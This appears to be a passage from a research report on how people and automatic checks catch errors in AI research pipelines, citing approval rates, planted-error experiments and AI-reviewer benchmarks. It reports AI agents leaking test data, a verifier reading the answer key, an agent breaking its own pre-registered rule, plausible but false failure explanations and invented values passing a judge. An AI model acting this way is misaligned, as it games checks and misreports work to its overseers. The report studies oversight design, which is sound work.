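The scientist did catch some things the agents had missed. One agent had confirmed that the minimum step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. The scientist looked at a plot and saw that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, because the setting had never taken effect.

### Trusting advice that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It could make a reviewer miss a fault even when the evidence is clearly visible.

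Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reading one image is a much smaller job than reviewing a project, but both require an expert to judge a conclusion they have already been given.

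The problem may not be specific to AI. The same paper cites an experiment in which doctors received advice written entirely by people, though some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made their decisions worse whichever label it had.

The opposite mistake is also common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time, and the other 3.9%. Making their own judgment first may have made them less likely to follow incorrect advice, though the task was also very different from reading mammograms. At a research checkpoint, such distrust would stop sound projects.

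It is hard to say which mistake would be more common at a research checkpoint. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the evidence it uses predates agents that work for long periods.

### Knowing what to do about it

Skill made a large difference in the Python study. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who uses agents every day isn't necessarily a good reviewer of work outside their field.

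A reviewer doesn't always need to know how to fix a problem. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist made only one fix in three sessions. More often, they described what looked wrong and the agents traced the cause. For example, after the scientist noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong crystal structure, two agents found and corrected a bias in how the system chose where to measure next.

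The scientist also made mistakes, including giving the agents the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The agents caught both. A pipeline that treats every human correction as final would lose this protection.

Leaving the diagnosis to the agents is riskier when they can explain a failure convincingly without understanding it. *Agon* describes a project whose search procedure had an inverted reward, so it kept expanding the worst option. The system attributed the poor results to how the algorithm explored, which sounded reasonable, and never inspected the rewards. A reviewer who accepted this explanation would have sent the project back to fix the exploration instead of the rewards.

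Agon's developers think 12 of the 22 kinds of failure on its list need a person to work out a new instruction each time they occur. Five of those also need someone watching continuously, because otherwise nobody would know anything had gone wrong. A person who appears at three scheduled checkpoints could easily miss these failures.

### Being willing to say no

Many systems depend on people's willingness to object. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

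The best data on how people respond at checkpoints come from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands or changing files. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

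Anthropic therefore tested whether people would refuse a request they should refuse. Partway through a coding session, it changed one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, but people who got through 50 requests may also have been clicking through requests faster from the start. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with an automatic check.

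People object far more often when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Similarly, in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time but asked for a correction after about 46% of prompts.

Reviewing research at a checkpoint is more like reviewing a plan than a single command, so the 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging. But people also reject plans because they change their minds or prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

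People who are careful with one kind of check aren't necessarily careful with another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the real figures could well be worse.

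Some people let the agent proceed without asking them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's data that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience. That may be sensible if they have learned which tasks are safe, but it also removes chances to say no.

None of this measures how willing people are to end a research project that has already taken days. HLER's developers recorded how the projects turned out but not how attentive people were at the gates. In the failed world-model project, the researchers went ahead even though an expert had warned that the idea might not work.

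### What a reviewer's time costs

Kong and colleagues describe FARS producing 100 papers in 228 hours. If a person spent 20 minutes at each of three checkpoints per paper, the checks would take 100 hours. Someone who worked eight hours every day, weekends included, would have only 76 working hours in those 228 hours.

A checkpoint's value depends on how many faults the reviewer catches. In the earlier ten-stage model, about 14 of 100 runs are faulty after stage 3. A 20-minute checkpoint there takes 2,000 minutes over the 100 runs, whatever the reviewer finds. The table uses the catch rate assumed earlier and, only as illustrations, the rates from the Python study and Anthropic's test.

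| Share of faulty runs caught | Faulty runs caught | Reviewer minutes per faulty run caught |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (assumed earlier) | 10.0 | 200 |
| 39% (hidden Python defects) | 5.6 | 360 |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands) | 1.9 | 1,030 |

At the 70% rate, the checkpoint saves time overall if catching a fault at stage 3 saves more than 200 minutes of somebody's time. At 13.6%, catching a fault has to save about 17 hours. False alarms raise the threshold. If the reviewer also flags 10% of the clean runs and needs an hour to clear each one, the threshold at the 70% rate rises from 200 minutes to about 250.

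Avoiding rework inside the pipeline is seldom worth that much. Catching the fault early saves rerunning seven stages, but in a pipeline that writes a paper for $15, those stages cost a few dollars and take hardly any human time. The case for the checkpoint depends on the harm the fault could do outside the pipeline. A colleague might spend a week on a follow-up study, or a university might buy a tutor that lowers its pass rate.

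*Counting the Bandages* offers a formula for how long to look. It assumes that the time needed to find a fault follows an exponential distribution with an average of κ minutes, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The best checking time is then:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

q is the chance that the work is faulty, R is the number of minutes needed to repair a fault, and c is the number of minutes lost by missing one. If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time.

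If a fault takes 20 minutes to find on average and an hour to repair, and missing it wastes ten hours, the threshold q† is 3.7%. After stage 3 the chance of a fault is 14.3%, so the reviewer should spend 27 minutes checking and will catch 74% of the faulty runs. A reviewer who believes faults are a tenth as common as they are will put the chance at 1.4%, which is below the threshold, and won't check. Skipping the check saves 27 minutes of review per run, but after counting the time lost to missed faults, the net loss is 30 minutes per run.

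An AI reviewer behaved much like this in a test. When the prompt understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The test used only one model and spelled out the costs, so people may behave differently.

The formula also assumes that anyone who searches long enough will find the fault, which isn't true if the reviewer's materials don't show it.

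### Can better materials help?

In Queen and colleagues' experiment, people with the records and the audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors as people without them. This is the most direct test of giving research reviewers better materials, but it can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the agent. The agent also needed checking, since it told one participant that the paper contained a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the participant pointed to a figure that explained the discrepancy.

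*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

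This suggests that a short record should contain things a reviewer can check quickly, such as the row counts in the tutor study. A paragraph defending the removal of "incomplete" rows might only make the mistake more convincing. None of these experiments tested whether listing the alternatives the agent considered also helps.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The evidence comes from AI-assisted decisions, not research checkpoints, but the method would be easy to adapt. Before opening the cleaned file, the reviewer could write down how many students it should contain. A reviewer who has written "1,000" is more likely to ask why the file has only 800.

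Feedback may also help. In the Python study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognizing a defect when they saw evidence of it. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

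The alertness that follows an obvious failure may not last. When a task with a hidden defect immediately followed one that had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, though that group had just six people.

A pipeline's operators could give reviewers regular feedback by occasionally planting a known fault at a checkpoint, telling the reviewers afterwards whether they caught it, and removing it before the run continues. This would also measure how many faults get past the checkpoint, which is unknown for most of these systems.

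## Can automatic checks replace the human ones?

Automatic checks can already do some of a reviewer's work, such as confirming that a number in a paper follows from the data. They are much weaker at judging whether it was the right number to calculate. Unlike a person, a program doesn't tire after many checks, but it tests only what someone designed it to test. An AI reviewer can look for a wider range of problems, but it may misunderstand a project in the same way as the AI that wrote the paper.

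### Recomputing numbers as the agent types them

*PAPERANCHOR* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a check that runs while an agent writes a paper. For each number, the agent must supply a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the number from the project's data. The software runs the recipe and compares the result with the number in the text. If the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, the agent gets a message with the line number and the calculated value.

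The recipe's result must match the printed number after ordinary rounding. The recipe can't simply contain that number, and it must read a data file that existed before the writing session and hasn't changed since. Otherwise, the agent could create a file to support whatever it had written.

To find out where such a check works best, Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts, based on eight real research projects. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better, and the rest changed a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review, under seven arrangements:

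| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available if the agent chooses to run it | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit of the finished paper by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic check at every edit, with a message | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check that blocks failing edits | 0 | 19.9 |
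| Software fills in the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Offering the check made almost no difference, although the agent had the same rules and software as in the automatic versions. The random refusals, which tested whether an agent corrects more errors just because it is made to stop and look again, helped very little.

Blocking the edit worked no better than sending a message, and it took more than twice as many turns. The agent always accepted the recalculated value, so a block had nothing to prevent. Even when a note from the "lead author" told it not to weaken the headline results, the agent with the automatic message corrected all 96 errors that made the paper's method look better. An agent whose training had rewarded it for protecting a result might resist more.

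The final audit was nearly as good at removing errors. But it also led the agent to change 14 numbers that had matched their recipes, 13 of them because of a disagreement about which models to count in one paper.

Other models used the optional check more, or were more careful without it. When the check was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, left 0.83 errors per paper, and Opus 5.5 left none. Nguyen and Bagci didn't run either model without the check, so they can't say how much offering it helped. With the automatic message, neither model left any planted errors.

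*The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026) describes a real project in which nothing enforced the rules. A developer had an autonomous research program study live recordings of the band Goose. The written method reserved 25 recordings for a final test, but the program used 22 of them while it was still choosing its approach. The method also included a warning against treating the first and last 90 seconds of every track as the composed part of the song. The code did so anyway, and the mistake spread to later analyses, figures and two draft blog posts.

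An automatic check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In early versions of PaperAnchor, a check that ran out of time did nothing, which looked the same as a pass.

### The right calculation of the wrong quantity

The planted errors were an easy test for PaperAnchor, because every altered number already had a correct recipe. To see how it handles mistakes that agents make on their own, Nguyen and Bagci randomly sampled 300 numbers that agents had added or changed in other drafts. Two Claude models, run separately, both marked 13 of them (about 4%) as wrong. People then recalculated 122 of the 300, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors.

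| Check | Errors caught, of 16 | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number among stored results | 3 | 8 |
| Recipe | 14 | 27 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Recipe and audit together | 16 | 31 |

The recipes flagged nearly two correct numbers for every real error. An agent could easily clear some of these false alarms, for example by adding a missing recipe.

In both errors that the recipes missed, the code had correctly calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the text. One paper reported 14 data series, and its recipe counted 14 entries. But two of them were variants of other series, so there were only 12 distinct series. PaperAnchor can't detect this kind of mistake, because the agent that writes the sentence also decides what the recipe should calculate.

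### Finding an error without lowering the score

Nguyen and Bagci also tested AI reviewers on 60 recent papers, after changing some numbers to contradict the rest of the text. When a paper had five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. But the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points.

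This is a serious weakness because some pipelines keep a revision only if a reviewer's score doesn't fall. A small penalty is partly defensible, since the correct values could still be found or worked out elsewhere in the paper, and a human reviewer might treat the wrong ones as typos. The scores are harder to defend in the test where the researchers removed the experiments section and every table. Opus took off about six points, Sonnet took off two and a half, and Haiku's average score hardly changed.

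The results of CRED, a benchmark for errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies, are much more encouraging. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew up a classification of errors and measured how many of them AI models detect. In papers with one error each, the first reasoning models found about 30%. The best models found about five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July.

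Both findings can be true because CRED counts whether a model reports an error, while a review score combines that error with everything else the reviewer thinks about the paper. When only one number was wrong, 57% to 72% of PaperAnchor's reviews quoted it, though some may have repeated it in their summary without realizing it was wrong. The reviewers were also writing general reviews, whereas CRED's models were specifically looking for errors. A pipeline would therefore do better to act on a list of reported errors than on a review score.

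### How far to trust a 99% detection rate

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection gets worse when a paper contains more than one error. Even if the detection rate stayed at 99%, a paper with ten errors would have about a 10% chance of being left with at least one undetected error. They also found that the models' confidence was too unreliable to show which papers no longer need human review.

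The 99% is the checker's *recall*, the share of real errors that it finds. *Precision*, the share of reported errors that are real, matters just as much, because a checker that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5 high, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99%.

Results from a different checker give a rough idea of how many false reports to expect. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and experts judged 83.2% of 316 reported mistakes to be real, which leaves about 53 false alarms. A person can dismiss those, but an agent that acts on every report might change correct text.

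This is a large improvement on the results in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, an earlier test with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a listed error. Some of its other reports may have described real errors that nobody had listed.

Errors in real projects may also be harder to find than those in a benchmark. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases in which a paper didn't match its code, along with 543 artificial ones. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that the best recall on the real cases was 46.7%. SciCoQA dates from January 2026, so the newest models may well do better, but the best models at about that time were finding five in six of CRED's errors. Comparing a paper with its code is a different task, so the gap doesn't show by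 itself that real errors are harder to find.

### Reviewers that can run the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest test of AI agents checking each other's research, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics.

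The journal's reviewers read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those described the limitation. The journal's editor, itself an AI agent, concluded that such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A check that objects to faulty and corrected papers at nearly the same rate is of little use for deciding which ones to accept.

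Running code was a much better way to decide which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms the reviewers had called major, 77 (49%) overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). A pipeline that acted on every major criticism and ignored the minor ones would have been wrong about half the time it acted, and would have missed some fatal problems.

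Sometimes reading the code was enough to find serious errors. During a pause in the normal reviews, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers had looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its study and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the agent withdrew the paper.

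The agents were worse at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, agents exceeded a usage limit, received thousands of error messages, and plotted them in a graph as the "collapse" of self-improvement.

Five projects from October 2026, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had similar problems. In each, an OpenAI model chose a question, did the research and wrote the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis from the project's records. It reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but recommended major revisions to four. Its main objections were about what the results meant.

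In one project, the OpenAI model studied whether a type of satellite data helps to match wetlands with similar water conditions. In its planned control tests, shuffled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the improvement, which broke a rule the model had written before it saw the results. After the review, the paper said the data had not been shown to help.

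Other objections came too late to fix the underlying problem. One project tested a correction that had very little to correct, so its negative result was largely predictable. The model could rewrite the abstract, but only a new experiment would have removed the weakness. When two other AI models later reviewed the five finished papers, 19 of their 20 reviews said that the main answer was partly predictable from the design.

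An earlier automatic check had helped with some designs. Before the main experiments, a second OpenAI model criticized each plan. For a study of Swiss crops, it objected to using the same map to calibrate and test the method, because both steps would share the map's errors. The research model switched to farmers' declarations. Claude later objected that the database of declarations also served two purposes, as the truth and as the labels for checking it. The pipeline allowed only one critique per project, so the second model did not review the revised plan.

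The research model accepted all 40 of Claude's objections at least in part. But no model repeated the full review with the records, so it isn't clear whether every correction was sound.

### Matching numbers to a list of results

Some pipelines check a number by looking it up in a record of results, which is simpler than recalculating it or asking a reviewer about it. AutoResearchClaw keeps a registry of every value its experiments produced, which the writing agent can read but can't change. Once the agent has written a draft, a program looks up each number in the registry under the experimental condition it is supposed to describe. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the program rejects the draft. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

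Liu and colleagues also removed this check from the test in which they kept the best of three autonomous runs per topic. The automatic judge then accepted five of the ten papers, up from three with the registry. But people inspected those five and found that three contained values no experiment had measured.

Removing the registry raised the number of accepted papers, but the number accepted without invented values fell from three to two. With only ten topics, both differences could easily be due to chance. The clearer result is that the judge accepted three papers with invented values, so its approval was no substitute for the registry.

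A registry check can't determine whether a real measurement answers the research question, as the cross-validation paper with eight identical results showed. It can also flag a correct number that an agent newly calculated from the raw data, because that number may not be in the registry. In Nguyen and Bagci's study, more than eight in ten of the numbers that their lookup program flagged were correct new calculations.

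Large projects create the opposite problem, because a wrong number can match a stored value by coincidence. Nguyen and Bagci changed the decimal numbers in papers based on ten code repositories, each with thousands of stored values. They still found a match for 91% of the changed numbers, compared with 95% of the originals. AutoResearchClaw should have fewer false matches because it searches only under the relevant condition, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many wrong numbers pass its check.

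### Do AI checkers share blind spots?

A second checker helps only if it catches some of what the first one missed. In the earlier ten-stage model, a final check that catches 70% of the 401 faulty runs leaves about 120. A second check that independently catches 70% of those would leave about 36. If it missed exactly the same runs as the first, all 120 would remain.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that AI pipelines are closer to the second case. Scientists who check each other's work usually have different training, equipment and incentives. Agents built on the same model share training data and systematic weaknesses, so when one agent confirms another's result, the confirmation may be only "an echo". A mistake that gets past them could also enter the training data of later models and influence their research.

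In software, it is already routine for the same model to write code and check it. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Claude Code.

Jeannot's argument is plausible, but the essay has no data on how often AI checkers make the same mistakes. The closest measurement comes from the two Claude models that Nguyen and Bagci used to audit the 300 numbers. Of the 16 errors that people found, both models caught ten, only one model caught four, and both missed two, so the models missed a quarter of the errors on average. If their misses were independent, we would expect about one error that both missed.

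An overlap of two instead of one is hardly evidence of a shared blind spot. Even a larger overlap would be hard to interpret, because some errors are harder for every checker to catch. A better test would compare pairs of checkers from the same company with pairs from different companies, on the same errors. The October projects used a reviewer from a different company, but the study had no reviewer from the same company for comparison.

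There is some indirect evidence of shared weaknesses. Maier reports that many of the 936 agents shared blind spots because they used the same families of models, but doesn't give a figure. When OpenAI tested its AI code reviewer, giving it less time to think hurt its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people. This could mean that models have trouble seeing their own kind of mistake, or that bugs in model-written code take longer to find.

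Using a different *method* of checking looks more promising. In the sample of 16 errors, PaperAnchor's recipes missed two and the Opus audit missed four, but they had no misses in common. Although Claude models wrote the recipes, the recipes caught rounding errors that the Opus audit missed. The audit caught cases where the recipe calculated the wrong thing. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because running a calculation doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the answer.

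Checkers can also make the same mistake because they read the same material. In an earlier audit, Nguyen and Bagci gave a Claude model the writing agent's recipes. It reported 40 errors, but a second audit without the recipes reached different conclusions about 17 of them. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe for the wrong quantity. Hiding the agent's explanation from the checker might therefore help more than switching to another company's model.

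Using many models doesn't solve this problem. Newsroom America reports that nine AI systems read reviews written by other AI systems and unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. The conference may have been wrong, but the nine recommendations weren't independent checks, because they were based on the same reviews.

The same is true of people, as the annotators in Gurram's experiment showed, so Jeannot's contrast with human science is too sharp.

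### What people still have to check

In the tutor study, a recipe and a registry would both confirm the 80% pass rate. An AI reviewer might ask about the 200 missing students, but if the files didn't show why their marks were blank, someone at the university would have to explain.

People are therefore most useful where the answer depends on something outside the project's files. They may know how an instrument behaves, why a record is missing or what a customer means by a "successful" result. They also have to settle disagreements about definitions, such as whether two variants of a data series count as one series or two. Someone also has to decide whether the question is worth answering, because recalculation can't establish that.

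Automatic checks create some human work. Someone has to choose the rules, confirm that the checks are running and investigate false alarms. HLER's fixed code also moves part of the human work earlier, because a person has to make sure the code is correct before projects use it.

People often can't do the remaining work without AI either. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the records but still doubted whether the results were reliable.

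Experts don't always give the right answer either. In a *DeepFact* (2026) experiment, unassisted PhD-level specialists were right 60.8% of the time when judging verifiable claims of the kind that AI research reports make. Having them recheck arithmetic that a program can do in a second would be a poor use of their attention.

PaperAnchor may give reviewers a quicker way to check what a number means. Each recipe includes a one-line description of what it calculates. For the tutor's 80%, an accurate description would be "passes as a share of students with a mark". If the paper says that 80% of *all* students with the tutor passed, a reviewer could see the mismatch without reading any code. Nguyen and Bagci suggest this comparison, but they haven't tested whether people or models would notice the difference.
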